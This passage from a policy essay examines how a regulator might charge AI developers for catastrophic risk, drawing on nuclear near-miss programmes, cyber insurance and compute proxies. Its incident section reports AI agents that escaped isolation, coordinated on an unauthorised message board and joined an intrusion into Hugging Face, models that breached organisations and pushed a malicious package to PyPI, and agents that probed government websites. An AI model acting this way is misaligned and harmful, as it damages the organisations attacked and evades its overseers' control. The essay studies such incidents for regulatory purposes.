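The estimate for 1980–1981 was 0.16 per 1,000, about a fourteenth of Sattison's figure of 2.3 for the 1970s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's report on those two years, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, concluded that the risk had fallen, though it could not show that every decline was statistically significant. Sattison warns against reading a longer trend into the reports, because the NRC changed its selection rules and risk models many times.

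From 2015 to 2024 the NRC found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period. But the yearly sum of their scores shows no significant trend, and two events account for about 65% of the ten-year total. A regulator that counted AI incidents without scoring them could therefore report progress in a decade when the risk had stayed the same.

### What the 2026 AI incidents would score

AI companies disclosed several events in 2026 that look like precursors. In its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, published in August, METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model,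 Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, which ran on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

To score the Hugging Face intrusion, a regulator would first have to say which catastrophe it might have led to. One candidate is $1 trillion of damage through the files that companies download from the site. The regulator would then need three probabilities, all on the assumption that the agents were already inside:

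- the chance that they could alter those files;
- the chance that nobody would stop them in time;
- the chance that they, or someone who took control of them, would use the access to do great damage.

With invented values of 10%, 20% and 1 in 1,000, the intrusion's score is their product, 1 in 50,000. For a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is then $20 million. If the last value is 1 in 10 instead, the score is 1 in 500 and the expected harm is $2 billion.

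Hugging Face's own security staff could probably give a fair answer about the files. The one observation that bears on stopping the agents is that OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. There is almost no evidence for the last probability. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, which suggests that this group was unlikely to destroy anything, but nobody has a record of how often agents that break into a company go on to damage it.

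Anthropic's PyPI package is easier to score in one respect, because it is known to have reached 15 systems. Analysts could compare that figure with the number of systems that normally install a new package before somebody removes it. They would still have to guess what the package would have done on a larger scale.

Probing a government site is an earlier stage, with more steps left to estimate. A serious incident can also have a low score. An agent that got into a site such as the portal for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, could expose the medical records of millions. That would be a grave harm, but it might fall far short of the catastrophes the charge covers.

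The regulator would also need a number to divide by to turn scores into a frequency, such as the total time that agents spent running with the chance to break out. Developers could work this out from their logs, but nobody has published it. Nobody knows how many breakouts went unnoticed, either. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error, whereas a stopped pump is easy to see.

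Until these numbers exist, an AI precursor programme should copy the part of the nuclear programme that Minogue trusted most. It could collect incidents, sort them by how far each one got, and compare the results with the risk models. If a model assumed one breakout in ten model-years and developers reported four in a single year, the regulator would know the assumed rate was too low without scoring anything.

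### Why crime statistics cannot replace incident reports

A regulator might hope to track whether total losses rise as AI improves, without studying individual incidents. Cybercrime seems the best place to try, since it happens every day. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. It then used a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending to produce its own estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion spent on defence.

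Some AI companies treat an extra $100 billion of damage as a threshold for stronger safeguards. That would raise the total by 20%, from $500 billion to $600 billion, which is well inside the interval. GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to directly show a gradual rise caused by AI. Many victims never report, the definitions of crimes change, and surveys measure different things. Better defences, some of which use AI, could also hide a rise in attacks.

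GovAI suggests watching other signs, such as AI-written code in captured malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in hiring by fraud operations. A regulator could learn from these signs that attackers had begun to use AI, but not whether AI had added $5 billion of harm or $50 billion, so they are of little use for correcting a charge.

### Correcting a past charge

A true-up is a later correction of a past charge based on new evidence. Suppose the $100 million charge on the invented model assumed one breakout every ten model-years and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a breakout ends in the $1 trillion disaster. In its first year, the model breaks out twice. The regulator can treat the earlier estimate as if it were a record of ten model-years with one breakout and add the new year to it, which gives three breakouts in 11 model-years, or 0.27 a year. It shouldn't simply replace the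 old rate with two a year, because a single year is a small sample. At 0.27 breakouts a year, the corrected charge is $273 million, so the developer owes another $173 million.

After a year with no breakout, the estimated rate would be one in 11 model-years and the charge $91 million, so the developer would get $9 million back. If the original estimate was right, the extra payments and refunds would cancel out on average. The law should fix in advance how much weight the original estimate gets. If that estimate counted as only one model-year of evidence, two breakouts would raise the charge to just over $1 billion.

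This corrects only the rate of breakouts. The 1 in 1,000 chance that a breakout ends in disaster remains a guess, and testing it would take many years. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 breakouts would have to pass without a disaster to show that the chance was no higher.

Whoever made the first estimate has a reason to defend it, so a different office should do the recalculation. When the NRC's commissioners moved the precursor programme to the agency's research office in 1998, they insisted that it stay independent of the staff who license plants. Starting with the analyses for 1992, plant owners have been able to comment on drafts. AI developers should have the same right, because their comments would catch errors of fact.

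The recalculation also has to happen on time. The NRC skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with newer ones and did not finish analysing them until 1997. An AI developer might no longer exist after such a delay. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe a better timetable in the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, where the Treasury repeats its exercise with insurers every year. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs the government $4–7 million a year, which is small compared with the charges in these examples.

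How far back a correction should go depends on what the incident revealed. Suppose it showed that a filter thought to let 1% of attackers through had let through 10% since the model's release two years earlier. If the developer had been paying $1 million a year, it should have paid $10 million, so it owes $18 million. If the filter failed only after an update, the correction should go back to the update. A change in the experts' opinion about how many people want to attack should affect only future charges, because the developer could not have reported it and no record shows when the old opinion became wrong.

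Repairs made after the incident should lower next year's charge but not last year's. The regulator should also recalculate last year's charge with the original method, correcting only the inputs. Otherwise, a developer could owe millions because the panel had bought a better risk model, and nobody could tell how much of the change came from the incident.

### Reports that don't punish the reporter

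In the example, a developer that hid both breakouts would pay $91 million instead of $273 million, so the true-up would give it a $182 million incentive to hide them. Sattison considers reporting by nuclear plants to be virtually complete, because the NRC has permanent on-site inspectors who would notice a missing report, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. He still lists fear of repercussions as a barrier that a precursor programme has to remove. AI developers have only just begun to admit embedded evaluators, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on reducing what developers lose by reporting.

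Spreading the correction across developers could reduce what a developer pays for reporting breakouts. If five developers with one model each shared a single breakout rate, with the same ten model-years of weight for each, reporting two breakouts would cost the reporter $36 million instead of $182 million. But each of the other four would also pay $36 million more, however careful they had been, and every developer would have only a fifth of the incentive to prevent breakouts.

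Charging less for reported incidents keeps more of that incentive. Suppose a developer that reports its own breakouts pays half of the extra $182 million. If the regulator discovers 30% of hidden breakouts, this discount would cut the fine needed to deter concealment from about $425 million to about $121 million. The government would collect less from honest developers, but it would learn about breakouts it would otherwise miss.

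Aviation has gone further, for reasons that apply to AI. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, and in 1976 handed it to NASA, which cannot punish pilots.

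Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA may not use the reports to take action against anyone, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way, it will still waive the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days, as long as the mistake was not deliberate and the person has had no violation in the previous five years.

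The scheme finds hazards very well, but it can't measure how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows what share of them people report. A rise in reports may only mean that more people have heard of the scheme. A true-up needs a reliable count, so it needs compulsory reports of clearly defined events. A separate confidential channel could take reports of everything else. Those reports would help the panel improve its risk models and would never change the sender's bill.

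Existing laws already make AI developers report some incidents, but they mostly cover harm that has happened:

| Law | Deadline | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Serious incidents |

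Of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in SB 53, three require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it would have to fit the fourth kind, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether it does. The EU's definition of a serious incident is also based on harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights.

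A law written for true-ups would require reports at an earlier stage. It could require one whenever a model gains access to a system without its operator's authorisation, whatever the model then does, just as a nuclear plant must report a failed safety function even if the reactor never needed it.

Removing names from near-miss reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are only a few frontier developers. Anyone in the industry who read an anonymous account of 1,200 agents on a secret message board would have known whose they were. In the Treasury's terrorism programme, an outside firm combines the answers of hundreds of insurers, so no single one stands out. Protection for AI developers would have to come from the rules on what the regulator may do with a report.

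## What cyber insurers do when loss data are scarce and losses come together

Insurers began selling cover against computer attacks in the late 1990s. Few companies reported such attacks, so insurers had to set prices with almost no record of losses. A government that charged for AI risk would start from much the same position, except that an insurer can refuse to cover a risk it doesn't understand.

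### How a premium is built

A premium has to cover the loss the insurer expects, its expenses, and a loading for the capital it keeps in case of a bad year. American insurers must file their rates with state regulators. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined 235 cyber filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California from 2007 to 2017. The simplest pricing was a flat rate for small businesses. In one example, the insurer estimated the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It added a load equal to 35% of the premium, so the customer paid $99.60 / 0.65, or $153.

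A load of that size is too small if losses occur together. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. The expected total is $10 million a year whether or not the losses are connected, but bad years can be much worse if they are.

| Total loss in a year | Chance if the losses are independent | Chance if one flaw hits every customer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 99% |
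| $10 million | 37.0% | 0 |
| $20–40 million | 26.1% | 0 |
| $50–990 million | 0.3% | 0 |
| $1 billion | Practically 0 | 1% |

Cyber insurers commonly hold enough capital to cover the worst year in 250. If losses are independent, $40 million is enough, because the total exceeds that only about one year in 290. If a shared flaw causes all the losses at once, the insurer needs $1 billion. Suppose expenses are $2 million and investors want a 10% yearly return on the capital needed beyond the expected loss of $10 million. With independent losses, that return is $3 million, so premiums must total $15 million, or $150,000 per policy. With the shared flaw, the return is $99 million, so premiums must total $111 million, or $1.11 million per policy. Each customer then pays about seven times as much, although its own chance of a loss is the same.

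Real insurers are somewhere in between. CyberCube's *Projecting Cyber Insurance Growth* estimates that about $20 billion of capital stood behind $8 billion of American cyber premiums in 2023. The estimate comes from a catastrophe model that CyberCube sells. A 10% return on that capital would be $2 billion, a quarter of the premium.

The capital standard also doesn't count losses rarer than 1 in 250 years. Suppose a tenth of each customer's risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest is independent. The flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of hitting every customer at once. The 1-in-250-year loss is still $40 million, so the insurer holds no extra capital and goes bankrupt if the flaw appears. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would have even less effect on the capital, and therefore on the price.

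### Prices from guesses, rivals and revenue

In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator how they had set their prices. Romanosky and colleagues found five methods: using outside reports, estimating or guessing, looking at competitors' prices, relying on the underwriters' experience, and adapting prices from other kinds of insurance. One insurer had set its rates "by analyzing the rates of the main competitors". Another used ten years of claims against managers of pension and benefit plans to forecast how losses would grow.

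Larger customers usually paid a base rate that depended on their size, multiplied by a series of factors. In one filing, the base rate was $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million of assets and $45,000 for one with $75–100 billion. The factor for the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, was 1 for $1 million and 4.786 for $10 million. Construction firms had a factor of 0.85 and health care providers 1.20. A health care company with $200 million of assets, and so a base rate of $7,000, would pay $7,000 × 4.786 × 1.20, or about $40,000, for $10 million of cover.

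Security also affected the price, but less. One California insurer multiplied the price by 0.80–0.90 if a company had an information security policy and reviewed it every year, and by 1.10–1.20 if it did neither, so a company that did neither would pay 22–50% more than one that did both. The insurers' questionnaires covered 118 topics, but most of the questions about security policies asked only whether the company had one. Only one questionnaire included a question about how much the company spent on security.

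The first questions on At-Bay's June 2026 *Cyber Renewal Application* are still about industry, web domains and revenue. Insurers ask for these facts because they are easy to check and because bigger companies tend to have bigger losses. An equivalent risk charge would depend mainly on the developer's sales and would hardly change when the developer bought a better filter.

Cyber insurers have had to work with poor loss data. ISO, a company that drafts standard policies and rates for American insurers, told the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) that outside databases of cyber incidents did not give a loss for every incident. It filled the gaps with a statistical model, whose early versions used just two variables, the number of records exposed and their type. The data are improving slowly. The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators,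 describes new reporting rules that separate cyber-only policies from cover added to other policies. RAND wants the federal government to collect incident data as well (Livesay, 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*).

A fair premium reflects the expected loss, so Woods, Moore and Simpson, in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, used the prices in 26 insurers' filings to estimate how large cyber losses are. They acknowledge that factors unrelated to losses also affect prices. An AI regulator might want to estimate losses from AI premiums in the same way, but if some insurers copy others, 26 prices would provide fewer than 26 independent estimates.

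Adapting prices from other products can ruin an insurer. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago gives the example of Penn Treaty, which sold long-term care insurance when it was a new product. The company's assumptions, based on its experience with other products, were too optimistic, and its failure became the second largest in the history of the American funds that protect policyholders. A government that undercharged for AI risk would not go bankrupt, so nothing comparable would force it to correct the price.

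### NotPetya, ransomware and CrowdStrike

Insurers have paid for only part of the damage in the largest cyber incidents. The insured losses below come from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), which Trout wrote before he joined an AI insurer.

| Event | Total damage | Insured losses |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry worm, 2017 | About $1 billion | $60 million |
| NotPetya worm, 2017 | About $10 billion | $3 billion |
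| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Tens of billions of dollars | $400 million to $1.5 billion |

Trout thinks insurers had priced these events well. His evidence is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it earns, which should usually be 40–60%. In 2017, despite the two worms, the American cyber loss ratio was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. Between 2015 and 2017, only about one in twenty of the insurers writing the largest and most complex policies paid out more than they earned.

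Some of the largest NotPetya claims were not made on cyber policies, which weakens the 2017 figure as evidence. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, nearly half of the insured total, under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and Western governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and it settled with its insurers in January 2024.

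Insurers began rewriting the exclusion before that case ended. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required cyber-only policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Premiums for those policies no longer include the risk of such attacks, although that risk is as large as before.

Cyber insurers lost much more money on ordinary crime. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when ransomware gangs, who lock a company's files and demand payment, became more active. In one survey of insurance brokers, more than half of clients saw prices rise by 10–30% in late 2020, according to GAO's *Cyber Insurance*, and insurers cut coverage limits for some industries, such as health care and education. American cyber premiums reached $4.6 billion in 2021, more than double the 2019 figure, according to the American Academy of Actuaries'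 *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023). The increase came partly from higher prices and partly from new customers and more cover. Insurers also began to require security measures such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password.

Prices and loss ratios have since returned to their earlier levels. Trout attributes the bad years to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on badly protected computers. He concludes that insurers price the dangers they have thought of quite well but fail on those they haven't. Life insurers model epidemics and came through COVID-19 without much trouble, but cyber insurers had not considered a pandemic.

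This distinction is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Cyber insurers knew about ransomware and pandemics but had not considered them in combination. An AI catastrophe could easily come from a similar combination of known dangers, so a list of the dangers insurers have thought of would give a regulator limited reassurance.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update. Insurers paid little, partly because many policies cover an interruption only after it has lasted several hours, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Losses from the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which spies reached American government agencies through a software update, were mostly uninsured. In both cases, premiums would have been a poor guide to the harm.

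### How far the catastrophe models disagree

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate how much one event could cost all their customers together. Trout collected published estimates of the worst cases, which include these:

| Year | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Loss to the American economy over five years, in a chosen scenario | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Loss to financial firms worldwide in the worst year in 100 | $270–350 billion |
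| 2019 | Insured American losses, in chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2023 | Loss to the American economy over five years, in a chosen scenario | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | Insured American losses in the worst year in 250 | $30 billion |

The highest figure is 46 times the lowest, but the two measure different things. Trout thinks estimates of the same thing might differ by at most a factor of ten. The two figures for insured American losses are close together, and CyberCube's $20 billion figure for capital is not far below them. Insurers can tolerate disagreement on that scale. If they held $30 billion instead, a 10% return on the extra capital would add $1 billion a year to the cost of cover, an eighth of the 2023 premium.

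Agreement between models does not prove them right. If the worst year in 250 costs insurers $30 billion, the chance of such a year in 25 years of cyber insurance is about 10%, so experience has barely tested the estimate. The $30 billion estimate of insured losses is less than 3% of the $1,100 billion estimate of economic losses, though the two describe different events. A charge would have to cover the uninsured losses too.

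Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated one core melt in 20,000. The insurers' figure, equal to 2.5 per 1,000, is within the range that Minarick and Kukielka calculated from near misses a year later. Trout also cites a 1992 review of actual accidents that supported the insurers' figure.

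The result is impressive, but a premium includes a loading for capital on top of the expected loss. In the example of 100 connected policies, customers pay eleven times the expected loss, so anyone who treated the whole premium as expected loss would overestimate the risk by that factor. Unless such a calculation removes the loading, an insurer that was only cautious about its capital will appear to have estimated the risk correctly. Nuclear insurers have also kept their exposure small, and after inflation they offer little more cover than they did in 1957.

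### Do insurers' conditions prevent losses?

Insurers could reduce risk by charging careless customers more or by requiring safety measures as a condition of cover. A low loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, is not evidence that either has worked, because higher prices also lower the ratio. If insurers collect $100 million in premiums and pay $70 million in claims, the ratio is 70%. If they then double their prices and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 35%, even though no attacks have been prevented.

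Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced, and they may have helped to finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. Insurers have also sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. Trout (2026) acknowledges in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that lawyers provided by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

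Trout replies that insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed on a few sensible requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intrusions on individual computers. But regulators, customers and companies' own bad experiences also pushed them to adopt such measures, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers added.

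Older kinds of insurance have a better reputation than cyber insurance for preventing losses. American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable for injuries and insurers sent inspectors into factories. Trout reasonably gives the insurers part of the credit, but machines and labour laws also changed in those years. A cyber insurer could get much better evidence of whether its requirements reduce losses by requiring a new security measure from a random half of its customers and comparing their claims with those of the rest, much as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution audits in Gujarat.

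Shared risk can even give an insurer a reason to prevent losses. *Embracing and Controlling Risk Dependency in Cyber-insurance Policy Underwriting*, by Khalili, Liu and Romanosky, considers an insurer that covers both a service provider and the provider's customers. For example, if a breach at the provider would cost each of 100 customers $10 million, halving a 1% yearly chance of that breach would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year. The insurer could therefore profitably offer the provider a large discount for better security. An insurer that covered only the provider would have less to gain. The argument is theoretical, but it would also apply to an insurer that covered an AI developer and the businesses using its model.

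### How insurers have responded to AI

Most standard business policies do not mention AI, so insurers may already owe money for AI losses that they never priced, and they have begun to remove this cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. ISO's standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and in July ISO confirmed that it was drafting another for AI agents. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use its own.

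CSIS gives several reasons for the retreat. AI losses vary enormously, from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers can't easily see which models their customers use or how. They also can't test the most capable models when developers restrict access, which the broker Gallagher Re thinks leaves them to "price uncertainty rather than risk". One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of companies at once. If an insurer's 100 customers all depend on the same model, one flaw could affect nearly all of them.

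Cyber losses, like AI losses, can hit many companies at once, and the difference is one of degree. CSIS considers cyber losses less connected because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software. But NotPetya did spread that way, and CSIS itself uses the CrowdStrike outage as an example of connected losses. Cyber insurers have survived such failures partly by keeping coverage limits low and excluding the worst cases, and AI insurers are doing the same.

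Several specialist insurers do offer AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. These products mostly protect businesses that use AI. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and Aon, the broker that arranged it, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for AI model developers. In mature markets such as property or cargo, a company can buy several billion dollars of cover.

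### Would insurance make frontier developers safer?

Based on the experience of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that rewards developers for reducing safety risks. Trout accepts that pricing each developer's technology will be very hard, but makes two replies.

His first point is that crude prices still discourage excessive activity. If the premium rises with sales or the scale of deployment, a developer that deploys more widely pays more, even if its insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one. That is true, but two developers of the same size would pay the same premium, so neither would save anything by spending $2 million on a filter.

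The second reply is that an insurer covering the whole industry would pay for safety work that no single developer finds worthwhile. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would lower each of five developers' expected losses by $4 million. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, but a mutual insurer covering all five would gain $10 million.

Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a law. He would make the few leading developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including those that insurers normally exclude, such as biological weapons. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would not be independent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly both considered captives. From his conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer catastrophic cover of up to a few hundred million dollars,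 for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Ordinary cyber policies usually cost 0.05–0.5% of the limit. He thinks nobody would sell cover much above $500 million, so the government would have to encourage a mutual or force insurers to form a pool.

The plan also depends on liability law. In comments on a California working group's draft report, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If victims of an AI disaster could prove their case only one time in ten, the expected claims and any discount for safety would be a tenth as large as if courts always awarded full damages.

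On the evidence so far, compulsory insurance would probably make developers better prepared for moderate accidents, because a specialist insurer would demand information and basic precautions. Its effect on the largest disasters is doubtful, because the insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit.

### Could the premium be the charge base?

Charging each developer a multiple of its insurance premium would spare the government from making its own estimate of the risk, but a premium for a few hundred million dollars of cover contains almost no information about a trillion-dollar risk.

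At Trout's 6–10%, $300 million of catastrophic cover would cost $18–30 million a year. If the invented model caused its $1 trillion disaster, the insurer would pay the full $300 million. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected payment is $30,000 a year, less than 0.2% of the premium. Smaller disasters are more likely, but even a 1 in 100 yearly chance of paying the full limit adds only $3 million to the expected yearly payment. Most of the premium would go to investors, who might want $30 million a year for putting $300 million at risk on a single customer.

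If the developer cut the probability of the trillion-dollar disaster by 90%, the insurer's expected payment would fall by $27,000, while a charge on expected harm would fall by $90 million. A premium that matched the insurer's own risk would therefore give the developer almost no reason to prevent the worst outcome.

Multiplying every premium by the same number doesn't correct for harm above the policy limit, because that harm can differ between models with the same premium. Suppose models A and B each have a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a disaster that uses up a $2 billion policy, so the expected payment is $20 million a year for each. A's disasters always cost $5 billion. B's cost the same, except that one in a hundred costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $50 million a year for A and about $150 million for B, so the regulator would have to multiply the premium by 2.5 for A and about 7.5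 for B. Choosing those multipliers requires an estimate of the expected harm, which the premium was meant to make unnecessary.

Premiums also change for reasons unrelated to risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Insurers had discovered a danger they had been ignoring and had lost much of their capital. A charge tied to the premium would have been far too low for years and then jumped within months. It would also tax insurance, so a developer could cut its bill by buying less cover or by using a captive insurer it owns and setting the price itself.

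Premiums can still be useful alongside a charge. The government could require insurance up to a limit of, say, $2 billion and charge each developer for the expected harm above it. If the hypothetical model also had a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a $2 billion accident, its total expected harm would be $110 million a year. The insurer would expect to pay $10.2 million of that, including its share of the trillion-dollar disaster, and the charge would cover the remaining $99.8 million. The developer would not pay twice for the same harm, but the charge would still depend almost entirely on the public estimate.

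## Charging on compute or capability when the estimate is too weak

Insurance premiums reveal little about the largest disasters, and expert panels can disagree by a factor of ten or more. A government that trusts neither could base its charge on a proxy that is easier to observe than risk and tends to rise with it. The main candidates are the compute (computing power) used to train a model, the abilities the model shows in tests, and how much of its service the developer sells.

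A good proxy rises with the risk, so that developers of more dangerous models pay more. Outsiders can observe it, and a developer can't easily change it without also changing the risk. England's window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851, failed on the last point. Richer people tended to have more windows, and an official could count them from the street, but an owner could lower the tax by bricking up windows without becoming any poorer.

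Payers respond to whatever measure a charge is based on. Faivre and Cen give the example of data centres, where a tax on electricity use encourages companies to use less electricity, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. A developer charged for compute will use less of it, which improves safety only if less compute means less risk.

| Proxy | Follows risk? | Observable? | Costly to change without changing the risk? |
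|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, from cloud and chip records | No |
| Effective compute | Somewhat better | Only in part | Somewhat |
| Tested capability | Best, for misuse | Yes, if evaluators get access | Mostly |
| Revenue or tokens sold | Only for risks that grow with use | Yes, from accounts and invoices | No |

### Training compute

Legislators already use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers must plan their compute before training, so a regulator can know the figure before the model exists. Irwin and colleagues rate a tax on operations as highly auditable, but also as a high risk to innovation.

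Suppose the government charged $1 million for every 10²⁴ training operations. A developer would owe $100 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and $10 million for one trained with 10²⁵.

A charge on training compute would not always be higher for a more capable model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI was getting better returns from extra training in the last stages than from a bigger initial run. If so, the charge would have been lower for GPT-5, even though it was the more capable model. Epoch was working from incomplete public information and expected later models to need more compute again. Compute may therefore still follow capability over several years, but a yearly charge would be wrong in the years when it doesn't.

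Distillation is a more lasting problem. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with far less compute. If the large model took 10²⁶ operations and the small one 10²⁴, the charges would be $100 million and $1 million, even if both gave an attacker nearly the same help. The EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which includes producing the large model's answers but not training the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

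Developers can also use compute when a model is running. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the test at one setting and 87.5% at another that used 172 times as much compute. A charge on training would have been the same for both settings.

Sammet and Wale propose a tax to slow progress towards human-level AI, based on the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters, the values a model learns. This is close to a tax on training compute, because the number of training operations grows roughly in proportion to each. In their example, the tax is $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text, and very little for a small model that detects skin cancer. They prefer a linear formula so that developers can't lower the tax by splitting the data into batches.

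The definition of "data" matters as much as the formula. The example uses the 45 terabytes of web text that OpenAI collected for GPT-3, of which it kept about 570 gigabytes after filtering. Taxing only the filtered text at the same rate would give a tax of about $13 million.

One commenter on the proposal objected that the danger comes mainly from the first company to reach a new level of capability, and suggested, as an illustration, taxing only models with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading one. That would suit harm from a race between developers but not misuse, because an attacker can still use a two-year-old model if defences haven't caught up. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could train several smaller models and combine them. The government could count them together, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it bases one annual fee on the total thermal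 power of several small reactors at a site.

### Effective compute

Trout bases his training fee on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the operations needed for the same result, the factor doubles and the fee stays the same. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a fourfold increase in effective compute was one of the triggers for a new assessment.

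The efficiency factor is itself an estimate, which Trout would leave to a government agency. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Over two years, the factor would grow eightfold on the central estimate, but it could grow anywhere from 3.3-fold to 28-fold. A $100 million charge on a training run could become $330 million or $2.8 billion two years later, depending on which end of the range the agency chose.

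A single factor for the whole industry would also undercharge the developer with the best methods, which are usually secret, and overcharge the others. Giving each developer its own factor would require private information that a proxy is meant to make unnecessary.

### Tested capability

Developers already sort their models into capability levels. OpenAI's framework rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Higher levels require stricter safeguards. Setting a dollar amount for each level in place of the safeguard requirements would turn the levels into a charge.

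Capability is the hardest of the four proxies to change without changing the risk, because a developer that really removes a dangerous ability has made its model safer. Measuring capability also accounts for distillation and late-stage training, since evaluators test the finished model.

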